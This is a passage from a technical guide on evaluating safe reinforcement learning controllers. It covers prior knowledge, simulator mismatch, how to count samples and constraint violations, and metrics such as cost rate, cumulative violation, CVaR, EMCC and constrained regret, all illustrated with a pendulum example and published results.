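An evaluator cannot close this gap but can look for signs of it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a constraint can be used purely to measure behaviour, without being given to the learner. In the pendulum test, the evaluator would constrain the speed and also record torque reversals, which are not part of the learner's cost. If the reversals rise sharply while the official cost stays at zero, the learner is probably satisfying the rule in a way that defeats its purpose.

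## Deciding what the learner starts with and which steps count

A learner needs prior knowledge to be safe from the first episode, even on the pendulum, where leaving the motor off can be unsafe. By conservation of energy, a rod that falls freely from near the top in Gymnasium's version reaches a speed of about 7.7 at the bottom, above the limit of 6. Evaluators therefore have to record the prior knowledge each learner starts with, because two learners with the same number of violations may have started with very different amounts of it.

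### What a safe start assumes

The rough initial model that Vignola and colleagues assume comes with a known bound, B, on its error. Together, the model and the bound define F₀, the set of all systems that the learner must treat as possible before it has any data. Their method then assumes that at least one policy π satisfies

C(π, f) ≤ d − Δ for every system f in F₀,

where Δ is a positive margin. With a budget of 5 and a margin of 1, a single policy must have an expected cost of at most 4 on every pendulum in F₀. The choice of B is delicate. If B is too small, F₀ may leave out the true pendulum, and the guarantee no longer applies. If B is too large, F₀ contains such varied pendulums that no single policy is safe on all of them, and the learner cannot start.

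SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, starts with the safe policy itself. This prior policy must stay within the budget on every system in F₀. With high probability, its expected future cost from any state on the true system must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This second condition is hard to meet because the learner hands over control in states that the prior policy would have avoided. For example, a prior policy that has only swung the pendulum gently may be bad at slowing a rod that is already moving at 5.9. In simulation, an evaluator can check the second condition by saving the states in which the prior policy took over, restarting from each one and measuring the cost that follows.

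Prior knowledge usually takes one or more of these forms:

- a cautious policy, such as an existing controller or a handwritten rule that brakes the robot
- offline data, meaning records of states, actions and next states that someone collected before learning began
- a simulator whose dynamics differ somewhat from those of the target system, where the learner can train a prior policy without risk
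- a known bound on the model's error, such as B.

The same method may need offline data on one system but not on another. Vignola and colleagues gave their Gaussian-process learner no offline data on the pendulum, but supplied some on the cart-pole so that it would start safely. Their neural-network version always begins with offline data, which may come from an unsafe policy. To include the effect of the initial model in their results, they trained five initial models on the same data and ran the learner five times from each.

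An evaluator can also test whether the starting policy is safe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this before its method, Dejavu, replaces the policy with better ones trained in a simulator. On two of the paper's three tasks, the test takes 256 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 256,000 steps, and has at most a 2.5% chance of certifying an unsafe policy. The paper is right to include these steps in its total, because the test runs on the target system and causes violations there if the policy is unsafe.

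Some learners start with no such help. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, assume no prior knowledge and say violations are inevitable early in training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the total violation of a learner that may break the constraint while it spends its first episodes finding a safe policy. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation is at most the number of those first episodes times the largest violation possible in one episode.

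### Building a mismatch between two simulators

To study a learner that trains in an imperfect simulator, an evaluator needs a second simulator to play the part of the real system. The difference between the two is then known and repeatable. Tangri and Calliess provide a good model for the procedure:

1. Set the training simulator to its normal values. In their two robot tasks, the motor gain (the force per unit of command), the mass and the damping are all 1 times normal.
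2. Draw the target system's values from a stated range. Their gain is between 1.1 and 1.3. In the navigation task, damping is between 0.65 and 0.9, and the robot carries out each command one step late.
3. Keep the draw fixed for the whole run and use the same draw for every method. Make a new draw for the next seed.
4. Run the same policy in both simulators and compare its costs, to measure how much the mismatch matters for safety.

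The direction of the mismatch matters as much as its size. Tangri and Calliess deliberately make the training simulator underestimate the cost on the target. On the pendulum, an evaluator could train with a gain of 1 and test with a gain of 1.2, so that a command of 2 produces a torque of 2.4. A swing that peaks at 5.8 in training might then exceed 6. A mismatch in the other direction would be a much easier test, because any policy that was safe in training would have a safety margin on the target.

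Many methods prepare for a mismatch by varying the training simulator's parameters, so the evaluator should report whether the target lies inside the training range. SPiDR, one of the methods Tangri and Calliess compare, trains with gains from 1.0 to 1.4. That range covers every gain the target can have, but the training does not vary the mass, damping or delay.

Changing only the parameters also keeps the form of the equations the same, but a real simulator may have the wrong equations as well as the wrong parameters. Wendl and colleagues test this kind of error with a simulated race car. The training simulator ignores the interaction between the tyres and the ground, and the target simulator includes it. They also add random disturbances of up to 0.25 to the actions, which range from −1 to 1, although the prior policies were trained without disturbances. Testing several sizes of mismatch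 is more informative than testing one, because it can show the size at which the method stops being safe.

### The interaction ledger

A model-based learner uses several kinds of experience, and published step counts often include only some of them. The evaluator should count each kind separately. In the table, a sample is one step on the target system, and a violation is cost incurred there.

| Entry | Counts as samples? | Counts as violations? | Reason |
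|---|---|---|---|
| Offline transitions | Yes, in a separate total | Yes, in a separate total | They come from the target system, but the learner did not choose the actions |
| Warm-up steps | Yes | Yes | The learner's own run needs them |
| Online steps | Yes | Yes | The learner acts on the target system |
| Model-generated steps | No | No | They are predictions and cost only computing time |
| Evaluation episodes | Only if the results affect training or the choice of policy | Only in the same case; otherwise report them separately | Otherwise they only measure the learner |
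| Resets | No, but report the number | No | A reset is not a step, but on a physical machine someone has to carry it out |
| Fallback interventions | Yes, every step the fallback controls | Only if a limit is broken | Changing controllers does no harm in itself |

Steps in a separate training simulator should be counted with the model-generated ones. These steps can be numerous. Dejavu uses 4.1 million for each new policy it proposes and may propose up to 50, compared with a budget of 10 million steps on the target for the two robot tasks.

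Evaluation episodes are the hardest to classify. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses periodic ten-episode tests to select one saved version of the policy from each run, then measures that version over 1,000 further episodes. The periodic tests count as samples because they help choose the policy, but the 1,000 episodes don't, because they only measure it.

Leaving out steps used only for measurement is fair, but it relies on simulated steps being easy to run. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) runs ten test episodes after every 1,000 training steps, and the learner neither stores nor learns from them. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, testing takes ten times as many steps as training. Tangri and Calliess use between 256 and 2,048 episodes to measure the cost of a single policy on their robot tasks. That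 is up to about 2 million steps, which few people could run on a physical robot.

Reported sample counts can also leave out the steps used for tuning. Tangri and Calliess report zero target steps for SPiDR and state that their totals exclude tuning trials and final measurements. But they chose SPiDR's level of caution by trying about five values, each on three versions of the target system. The zero is correct for the training run alone, and it doesn't show that SPiDR can be set up without access to the target.

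The number of times the prior policy takes over as a fallback helps to explain a low violation count. If the prior policy controls most steps, the violation count mainly reflects how safe that policy is. Without the number of takeovers, a reader could not tell whether the learner has become safe or still relies on the prior policy to prevent violations. Wendl and colleagues plot this number during training, and it falls as SOOPER learns.

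### Two million offline steps and 100,000 online

In one test, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy on 2 million offline transitions from PointGoal1, Safety Gym's Level 1 Goal task with the Point robot. A hypothetical learner could start from such a policy and reach a target return after, say, 100,000 online steps.

The learner uses 100,000 samples if the offline data is excluded and 2.1 million if it is included, with 95% of the larger total collected before online learning began. The smaller figure is useful to someone who already has the data, perhaps from years of running an older controller, and wants to know how much more interaction the learner needs. Someone who has a new robot and no data needs the larger figure.

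The choice of count can change which learner appears more sample-efficient. Suppose a second learner starts from nothing and reaches the same return in 1 million steps. The first learner needs a tenth as many steps by the online count, but more than twice as many by the full count. If both learners start from the same data, the online count is enough to compare them. Wendl and colleagues started all the methods in this test from the same prior policy.

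Violations need the same two totals. Suppose the offline data contain 40,000 unsafe steps out of 2,000,000, and the learner adds 500 in 100,000 online steps. The online cost rate is 500/100,000, or 0.5%, and the full cost rate is 40,500/2,100,000, or about 1.9%. Dividing only the online violations by all the steps is a mistake. It gives 0.02%, which makes the learner look 21 times safer than it was online.

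Published comparisons can go wrong even when the steps are much simpler to count. Liu and colleagues report that their model-based method converged on PointGoal1 after 5,000 learning steps, plus 5,000 initial steps with a random policy, while a model-free method needed 4 million. They describe their method as 40 times more efficient, but their counts give a ratio of 400 with the random steps included and 800 without them.

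### Violations from before learning began

Unsafe data help a learner that has to discover what is unsafe. Liu and colleagues fit a classifier that predicts whether a state breaks a constraint. Because unsafe examples are rare, a classifier that labeled every state safe would be right most of the time. They therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and limit the ratio of one to the other in training. They suggest the unsafe examples could come from historical records, such as a public dataset, or from a simulator.

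If a learner starts with data that includes past accidents, those accidents should not count as its violations, because it did not cause them. But it benefits from the data, and a learner without it may have to cause similar accidents to learn the same thing. The fairest comparison gives both learners the same dataset. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report the number of unsafe steps in the dataset alongside the number taken during training.

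Warm-up violations are different because they happen during the learner's own run. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) explain that some of their violation curves start above zero because most of the methods they compare first collect steps with a random policy, before any learning. Both the steps and the violations stay in the totals. Two of the model-free methods have no warm-up. Shifting every curve down to start at zero would erase real violations from the methods that need one.

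An evaluation also misses these violations if it starts counting late. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often a learner exceeds its cost limit, but only after the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for studying whether a learner eventually stays within its limit, but it doesn't measure safety from the first episode, and it leaves out the period when violations are probably most numerous.

### Counting violations on the behaviour that gathered the data

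Many learners add random noise to their actions during training, to try things they would not otherwise do, and remove it for tests. Suppose a pendulum policy without noise reaches a speed of 5.8 on 40 of an episode's 100 steps and is slower on the rest. It never exceeds the limit of 6, so its test cost is zero. Suppose also that, in training, noise in the torque shifts the speed on each of those 40 steps by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each of those steps then has a 16% chance of exceeding 6, and the expected episode cost is about 6.3, over the budget of 5. Test episodes alone would not reveal that the learner was over budget throughout training.

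Published results often come from test episodes. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports far fewer violations than its rivals over a million training steps, but takes all its results from ten test episodes after each update. These results measure how safe the successive policies were under test conditions and leave out violations made while the learner was gathering its data. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* adds the same small disturbance to all actions in training and testing, but its PPO learner still turns off its own exploration noise for the tests.

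Training and testing can differ in more than noise. In training, Yu and colleagues replace any action that looks unsafe with one from a separate safety policy, and on most tasks they end the episode at the first violation. In tests, they look for a compromise between the two actions that still appears safe, and they let the episode continue after a violation. Ending an episode at the first violation caps its cost at 1, so the training and test counts are not comparable. Yu and colleagues report them separately and treat the training count as the main measure of safety.

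Test episodes are still necessary to average over varied layouts or starting positions. Wendl and colleagues average each estimate over 128 episodes, with the fallback rule active, as it is when the learner gathers data. To estimate whether πₙ met the budget during learning, the evaluator should also keep the exploration noise on in these episodes. A test without noise suits the finished controller if it will run without noise in use, but it cannot replace the training record. On a CRAX task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, Tomilin and colleagues found that every method was within the budget at the end, but all except one had exceeded it during training.

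## Counting constraint violations during training

A full training record lists the cost of every step the learner took while gathering data. To compare learners, the evaluator has to reduce this record to a few numbers, and which learner looks safer can depend on the numbers chosen. In the pendulum example, Learners A and C each spent 40 of their 1,000 steps over the speed limit. C never spent more than 4 steps over the limit in one episode, but A spent 12 in its third episode, exceeding the budget of 5.

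The table shows eight measures for the three learners. N is the number of episodes (10 here), Cₙ is the cost of episode n, and d is the budget.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Σ Cₙ | 40 | 265 | 40 |
| Cost rate | Σ Cₙ / total steps | 0.04 | 0.265 | 0.04 |
| Unsafe episodes | number of episodes with Cₙ > d | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Signed excess | Σ (Cₙ − d) | −10 | 215 | −10 |
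| Cumulative violation | Σ max(0, Cₙ − d) | 7 | 215 | 0 |
| Normalised cumulative violation | Σ max(0, Cₙ − d) / (d × N) | 0.14 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Largest episode cost | max Cₙ | 12 | 30 | 4 |
| Mean cost of the worst 20% of episodes | mean of the two largest Cₙ | 8.5 | 30 | 4 |

B comes last on every row, so any of these measures would identify a learner that ignores the limit. Whether A or C ranks higher depends on the measure. Both are designed to be safe, and most evaluations compare learners of this kind.

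### Cost rate, and the case for it

A learner that trains for longer will usually have a higher total cost, even if it is no less safe. Dividing the total by the number of training steps gives the cost rate, usually written ρ. Ray and colleagues chose it as Safety Gym's measure of safety during training, though they acknowledged that the choice was "nonobvious and potentially controversial".

They argue for the cost rate partly because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. The rate is also easier to interpret than a total, since 0.04 means the pendulum was over the limit 4% of the time. It allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although they warn that a much longer run can dilute bad behaviour early in training. If A trained for another 90 episodes at zero cost, its rate would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, even though the accident in the third episode would be just as bad.

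The cost rate also provides a quick check on the budget. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average episode cost, so the average training episode was within budget if

ρ × average episode length ≤ d.

Safety Gym's limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, so the rate must be at most 25/1,000 = 0.025. For the pendulum, the threshold is 5/100 = 0.05, so A and C pass and B fails.

A learner can pass this check and still produce an unsafe policy. Eckel and colleagues trained constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a model-free method designed to enforce the constraint at every update, on PointGoal1. Its cost rate during training was 0.01, or about 10 per episode, well within the budget of 25. The finished policies averaged 42.6 per episode. This average is rough because it comes from only ten test episodes for each of three runs, but it is far above the budget.

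A method's violation rate during training can be much higher or lower than that of its final policy. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reports both an "episodic" cost rate, from tests of the policy, and a total cost rate, from all of training. On a cart-pole task with a limit on angular speed, four methods produced final policies that were unsafe on at most 0.1% of steps, but their total cost rates were 1.8%, 2.1%, 9.1% and 16.6%. On a task that limits the speed of a four-legged robot, one method had a total cost rate of 8% and a final rate of 27%, probably because the robot couldn't run fast enough to break the limit early in training.

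Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that a run in which the cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run with a steady cost, although the swings are clearly worse. Suppose a fourth pendulum learner alternates between episode costs of 0 and 8. Its cost rate is 0.04, the same as for A and C, but half of its episodes are over budget.

### Whether cost within the budget should count

Counting only the cost above the budget would separate these learners. Ray and colleagues considered this but rejected it, arguing that equal total costs typically carry equal risk. On this view, A and C were equally unsafe because each spent 40 steps over the limit, regardless of how those steps were spread over the episodes.

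That is right if harm adds up step by step, but it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's argument for preferring constraints to treating safety as one more objective to improve. The paper argues that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the budget marks that point. If so, C's four steps per episode did no harm worth counting, while seven of the steps in A's third episode did.

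Whether to count only the excess over the budget or every unsafe step depends on where the budget came from. If an engineer has worked out that the motor can tolerate five fast steps per episode, only the steps beyond those five matter. If the evaluator copied the budget from another study, as many have with 25 in 1,000, it doesn't show what the system can tolerate, and it's safer to count every unsafe step.

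An evaluator who counts the excess must also decide whether good episodes can make up for bad ones. The signed excess lets them. A's signed excess is −10 because its nine other episodes were below budget by a total of 17, which more than cancels the 7 by which the third was over. C's is also −10, so the bad episode has disappeared. The quick check on the cost rate has the same flaw, because a learner passes it exactly when its signed excess is zero or less. Cumulative violation gives no credit for episodes below the budget, so it is 7 for A and 0 for C. (Regret theory calls these weak and strong sums, and Zuo and colleagues use the strong kind for per-step limits.)

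Averaging also lets good episodes offset bad ones, and it is easy to do by accident. *CSPO* counts a violation when the average episode cost in an epoch (a block of training) exceeds the limit. If A's ten episodes made up two epochs of five, the average costs would be 4.2 and 3.8, and A would have no violations.

Averaging over separate runs can have the same effect. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) used 100 randomly generated grid worlds of 64 cells each to test a method that adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost. Versions with a fixed penalty had an average cost within the limit from the second round of training onwards, but their violation counts kept rising. A penalty that was large enough for some grids was too small for others, and the safe grids pulled the average down.

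### How often, and by how much

The number of unsafe episodes is the easiest measure to explain, but it treats a cost of 6 and a cost of 60 as the same. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* is one of several recent papers that report severity as well. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses two measures, where U is the number of unsafe episodes:

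violation rate = U / N

violation magnitude = Σ max(0, Cₙ − d) / U

A has a rate of 0.1 and a magnitude of 7, and B has a rate of 1 and a magnitude of 21.5. The cumulative violation is the product of the rate, the magnitude and N, so reporting the rate and magnitude separately shows how often the learner went over budget and how far over it went.

The magnitude is misleading on its own. If A's fourth episode had a cost of 6 instead of 4, its magnitude would fall from 7 to 4, because the average would include a second, very small violation. A would look less dangerous despite breaking the limit more often. For C, which has no unsafe episodes, the formula divides zero by zero.

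A count of unsafe episodes should be reported with the total number of episodes. Ma and colleagues trained their model-based method for 100 episodes on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a limit on its average speed. It exceeded the limit in 1.7 episodes on average. Two constrained model-free methods exceeded it in 108 and 203 episodes, but they trained for 1,000. The better of the two had 64 times as many unsafe episodes as the model-based method, but only about six times the rate, at 10.8% against 1.7%. The rate is a better guide to the risk of each episode, but the count matters more to someone who needs to train a controller once to a given standard, because the slower learner needs the extra episodes.

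After 100 episodes each, the model-free methods had no violations, while the model-based method had 1.7. Ma and colleagues explain that the model-free agents had not yet learned to run, so they couldn't go too fast. Their returns were at most 670, compared with 1,456 for the model-based method. A low count is therefore hard to interpret without the return, and a count of zero over a few episodes is weak evidence of safety in any case.

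### Policies and episodes

Cumulative violation grows with the length of training, and an excess of 7 is larger relative to a budget of 5 than to one of 25, so totals from different studies aren't directly comparable. Tomilin and colleagues therefore divide by the length of training and by the budget. Their measure for CRAX is

CumViol = 1 / (d × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt,

where training runs from step T₀ to step T₁, the integral covers that period, and Ĉ(t) is the measured episode cost of the policy after t steps. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. Zero means that the learner stayed within budget throughout, and 0.5 means that its cost was over by half the budget on average. The table's normalised version is the same calculation with a sum over episodes in place of the integral, which gives 0.14 for A and 4.3 for B.

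Tomilin and colleagues evaluate the policy at intervals and compare its average cost with the budget, while the table's version measures individual training episodes. The two are equivalent in a deterministic system with a fixed start, so the pendulum example cannot show the difference, but they can differ widely when layouts or starting positions are random.

The policy described earlier incurs a cost of 100 in ten episodes out of 100 and no cost in the rest. Its average cost of 10 is within the budget of 25, so its excess as a policy is zero. But its episodes have a total excess of 10 × 75 = 750, or 0.3 after normalising. A learner that ran this policy throughout training would have a perfect score on the CRAX measure.

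Counting by episode can also be unfair to a method whose guarantee covers only a policy's expected cost, as that of Vignola and colleagues does. Suppose a pendulum policy incurs a cost of 0 from half of the starting positions and 10 from the other half. Its expected cost is 5, which meets the budget, yet half of its episodes are unsafe. To check whether the method does what its designers intended, an evaluator should estimate each policy's expected cost, as Vignola and colleagues do by averaging over separate evaluation runs. Counting unsafe episodes is the right way to find out what would have happened to the motor.

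### Violations on the way to a safe policy

Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four constrained methods on the eight easiest CRAX tasks, with ten runs of each. On Humanoid Velocity, the speed-limit task, every method but one went over budget before finishing within it. By this measure, P3O, which keeps raising its penalty on cost while the learner violates the constraint, had an average overshoot larger than the whole budget, although a table of final scores would list it as safe.

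FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, was the only method that never exceeded the limit, but it also barely learned the task. Like the HalfCheetah learners after 100 episodes, it may have stayed under the speed limit mainly because it had not learned to run.

P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task where methods went over budget, except Point Circle. It also learned fastest on average, so it would have looked like the best of the four methods in a comparison based on learning speed and final cost.

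Cumulative violation also showed an improvement that is barely visible in final scores. PPOLag is PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost. The adjustment tends to lag behind the learner's behaviour, so the penalty overshoots and the cost swings back and forth. PPOPID adjusts the penalty to damp these swings. The two methods ended training with similar results, but PPOPID had the lower cumulative violation on every task where either violated the constraint. Ray and colleagues worried that the cost rate would not show differences of this kind.

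On Point Push and Point Circle, every method violated the constraint noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the learner having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Ray and colleagues had similarly argued that model-free methods that don't store past experience have to keep having accidents to learn from them. They therefore singled out model-based methods and methods with a memory as promising. The CRAX results can't test that, because all four methods are model-free.

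### The worst episodes

A learner's largest episode cost measures how bad its worst episode was, but not how often it violated the constraint. It also tends to rise with the number of episodes, because a longer run has more chances to exceed the previous maximum, so it is only comparable between runs of the same length.

An average over the worst episodes is steadier. The usual choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. In symbols,

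CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this is just the average of the ten highest costs. For the policy with a mean cost of 10, it is 100.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within the budget. This test is stricter than the usual constraint on the mean, but a tail-safe policy can still go over budget in some of its worst episodes. They tested the finished policies from nine combinations of five standard methods and three navigation tasks. None passed, with averages between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

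Mean cost doesn't show how high the cost is in the worst episodes. On PointGoal1, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes contributed 13.9 of the 19, and the rest had an average cost of less than 6. Two other methods had similar mean costs, 52 and 55, but their worst tenths averaged 134 and 229.

The fraction α has to appear next to the result. Eckel and colleagues report the average of the worst half, which is much less sensitive to rare accidents than the average of a smaller fraction. It can still be informative: for their CPO policies on PointGoal1, the worst half averaged 85.2, exactly twice the mean of 42.6, so the other half of the episodes must have had no violations.

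Measuring the tail during training is harder, because a learner may run each policy for only one episode. The evaluator can pool all the training episodes, as in the table's last row. For A, the worst 20% are episodes 3 and 6, with costs of 12 and 5, which came from two different policies. Their average, 8.5, fairly describes what the system went through, but it doesn't measure the risk of any one policy. To measure that risk, the evaluator has to freeze the policy at intervals and run each frozen version many times, which is practical in simulation but rarely on a real machine.

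*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) treats low cumulative cost during training as the main aim of safe exploration. A complementary aim is to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost. A learner can achieve either aim without the other, so an evaluation needs at least one measure for each.

### Runs of unsafe steps

None of these measures uses the order of steps within an episode. Eckel and colleagues argue that the order matters because breaking a limit for a long stretch is usually more harmful than breaking it briefly several times. They add that brief violations are more useful for learning. A learner finds out where the edge of a forbidden zone is by repeatedly crossing it, not by moving around inside the zone.

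Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. It takes five steps to calculate:

1. Choose a part of training. They use thirds, so that late behaviour can't affect the score for early exploration.
2. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes collected between two updates of the policy, keep the highest of these scores.
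4. Keep only the worst rollouts, for example the worst 10%.
5. Average their scores.

If the 12 unsafe steps in A's third episode came in a single run, the episode's score is 12/100 = 0.12. If they came in six separate pairs, the score is 2/100 = 0.02. The episode cost is 12 in both cases, and every measure in the table also stays the same.

The fourth step can change the score considerably. Suppose that each episode is its own rollout and that all the unsafe steps in an episode are consecutive. Averaging over all ten episodes would give both A and C a score of 0.04, which is their cost rate. Keeping only the worst 10%, here one episode, gives 0.12 for A and 0.04 for C. EMCC is therefore partly a tail measure, and some differences in EMCC may come from the tail rather than from the order of safe and unsafe steps.

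Eckel and colleagues tested five model-free methods on Circle2D and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs of each. The best evidence for their measure comes from the hardest Circle2D level. CPO and WCSAC, which constrains the tail average of cost instead of the mean, both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In a 50-step episode, these scores correspond to 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps.

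If anything, the comparison is biased against CPO, which collected ten episodes per rollout while WCSAC collected one. Because the third step keeps only the worst episode in each rollout, CPO was scored on the worst of every ten episodes and WCSAC on every episode, yet CPO's score was still lower.

Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely than WCSAC. But CPO's final policies had an average cost of 8.28, over the budget of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01, so WCSAC was the better choice for someone who wanted a safe controller at the end of training.

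A more serious failure occurred on the three harder Circle2D levels, where TRPO-Lag, another method with an adjustable penalty, had the lowest EMCC of all five methods in the last third of training, at about 0.2, but also the highest cost rate. It had settled on a direct route through the forbidden circle, and its finished policies had a cost of 9 or more per episode. Nine consecutive violations in a 50-step episode score only 0.18, so a policy that breaks the limit in the same way every time can have a low score. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of episode costs. A low, steady score with a cost above the budget means that the learner has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

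On PointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task, SAC-Lag spent 33% of its training steps in violation and TRPO-Lag spent 17%. But in the last third of training, SAC-Lag had the lower EMCC, 0.21 against 0.58. Eckel and colleagues count this as another case where the cost rate is misleading, but it is a weaker one because SAC-Lag's finished policies incurred a cost of 182 per episode, more than seven times the budget. The EMCC scores show that SAC-Lag's violations came in shorter unbroken stretches, which would do little to reduce many kinds of damage.

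They also argue that EMCC works better for episodes that end early. On HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot must hop forward without going too fast, TRPO-Lag had a lower average episode cost than a method called SAC-LB in the first third of training. But its episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. Dividing by episode length corrects for the short episodes here, but it can overcorrect. A robot that falls over after four steps, three of them unsafe, scores 0.75, far more than a pendulum that swings too fast for 12 steps in a row.

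Another weakness is that one safe step resets the count. If a pendulum alternates between ten steps over the limit and one step under it throughout the episode, it is unsafe about 91% of the time, but its score is 0.10, lower than A's 0.12.

Splitting training into parts was probably as useful as the score itself. On HopperVelocity, CPO's EMCC fell from 0.79 to 0.31 and then 0.18 over the three thirds, while SAC-Lag's rose from 0.61 to 0.94 and then 0.97. A single number for all of training would not have shown that CPO was getting safer while SAC-Lag was getting worse. An evaluator can split the cost rate or the cumulative violation in the same way.

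*CSPO* applies a similar idea to whole epochs. Its "time to safety" is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. If each pendulum episode counts as an epoch, A's time to safety is 1, because it exceeded the limit in the third episode and was back within it in the fourth. The learner that alternates between 0 and 8 also has a time to safety of 1, so the number of separate violations has to be reported too. B never recovers, so it has no time to safety, and an average that leaves out such learners would favour methods that fail completely.

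### Matching the measure to the harm

If every fast step wears the motor's bearings by the same amount, total cost is the right measure, and A and C did equal damage regardless of when it happened. The total is more useful than the rate here because a bearing fails after a certain amount of wear, however long that takes. The rate is useful for comparing runs of different lengths.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that limits on the cost of an episode suit quantities such as energy consumption or the use of a shared resource. If a robot starts each episode with a full battery, energy saved in one episode can't help in the next, so cumulative violation is the right measure. Signed excess is correct if unused energy carries over, as with an annual budget, because episodes below the limit then make up for those above it.

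For accidents and damage, Zhang and colleagues recommend a limit on every step instead. Suppose that a single fast step could snap the pendulum's rod. The budget is then zero, and the ranking of the learners changes. A has nine unsafe episodes and C has ten, although C looked at least as safe as A on every row of the table. On a physical pendulum, C would have broken the rod in its first episode and A in its second, so neither would have reached those totals. The time of the first violation is therefore more informative than any sum over the whole of training.

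If a catastrophe is unlikely in any one episode, the training record may be too short to contain one. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate each policy's tail average from many test episodes.

Damage can also depend on how long a violation lasts without a break. A motor that heats up at high speed and cools down between bursts may survive six bursts of two steps but not one burst of 12. The longest run of unsafe steps measures this exposure. It is better not to divide it by episode length, because a motor that overheats after ten steps at high speed does so whether the episode lasts 50 steps or 1,000.

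Evaluators often don't know which kind of harm a future user will care about. Publishing the cost at every step, with each policy update and the start of each episode marked, lets readers calculate EMCC or any measure in the table.

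## Measuring regret against the best safe policy

Learner C never exceeded its budget, so its cumulative violation was zero. But it collected a total return of only 280 over ten episodes, while the best safe policy would have collected 800. Regret measures this difference, which is 520 here. An evaluation needs regret as well as violations because a learner can keep its violations low by learning slowly.

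### Cumulative, simple and constraint regret

Write R* for the return of the best policy that meets the budget, which is 80 on the example pendulum. The cumulative regret after N episodes is

Σ (R* − R(πₙ)), with n running from 1 to N.

Every episode below 80 adds to this sum. Simple regret is the gap for the final policy alone, R* − R(π_N), so it excludes return lost in earlier episodes. Constraint regret is the sum of each policy's cost minus the budget, Σ (C(πₙ) − d), which is the same as the signed excess in the previous section.

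Ray and colleagues also call Safety Gym's cost rate a form of regret. It is implicitly measured from zero cost rather than from the budget, so C's four permitted steps per episode count as regret.

Theorists call regret weak if good episodes can cancel bad ones in the sum, and strong if the sum counts only the shortfalls. Strong cumulative regret is Σ max(0, R* − R(πₙ)), and strong constraint regret is the cumulative violation.

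| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 561 | 800 | 280 |
| Cumulative regret, weak | 239 | 0 | 520 |
| Cumulative regret, strong | 239 | 90 | 520 |
| Simple regret | 4 | −15 | 34 |
| Constraint regret, weak | −10 | 215 | −10 |
| Constraint regret, strong | 7 | 215 | 0 |

A lost about 30% of the return available to a safe policy, and C lost 65%. A's simple regret is only 4 because nearly all of its loss came in the first few episodes.

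B's weak regret is zero. It fell short of 80 by 50, 30 and 10 in its first three episodes, a total of 90, and then exceeded 80 by a total of 90 in the other seven because it ignored the speed limit. Counting only the shortfalls, as the strong version does, raises B's regret to 90. That is still the lowest of the three, so the strong version doesn't solve the problem on its own, and regret is meaningful only alongside a measure of violations.

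### How much regret cancellation can hide

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) set out the weak and strong definitions and pointed out that weak sums allow "error cancellations". A bound on the strong sum implies a bound on the weak one, but not the other way round.

Cancellation can affect return and cost at the same time. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that alternates between an unsafe policy with a high return and an overcautious one with a low return. Suppose that on the pendulum the unsafe policy has a return of 85 and a cost of 10, and the overcautious policy has a return of 75 and a cost of 0. Both weak regrets are zero after every second episode, although half the episodes are unsafe. The strong regrets each grow by 5 every two episodes.

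Methods with an adjustable penalty on cost, such as PPOLag, tend to swing back and forth in this way. The average of their policies over time can approach the best safe policy even if no single policy does.

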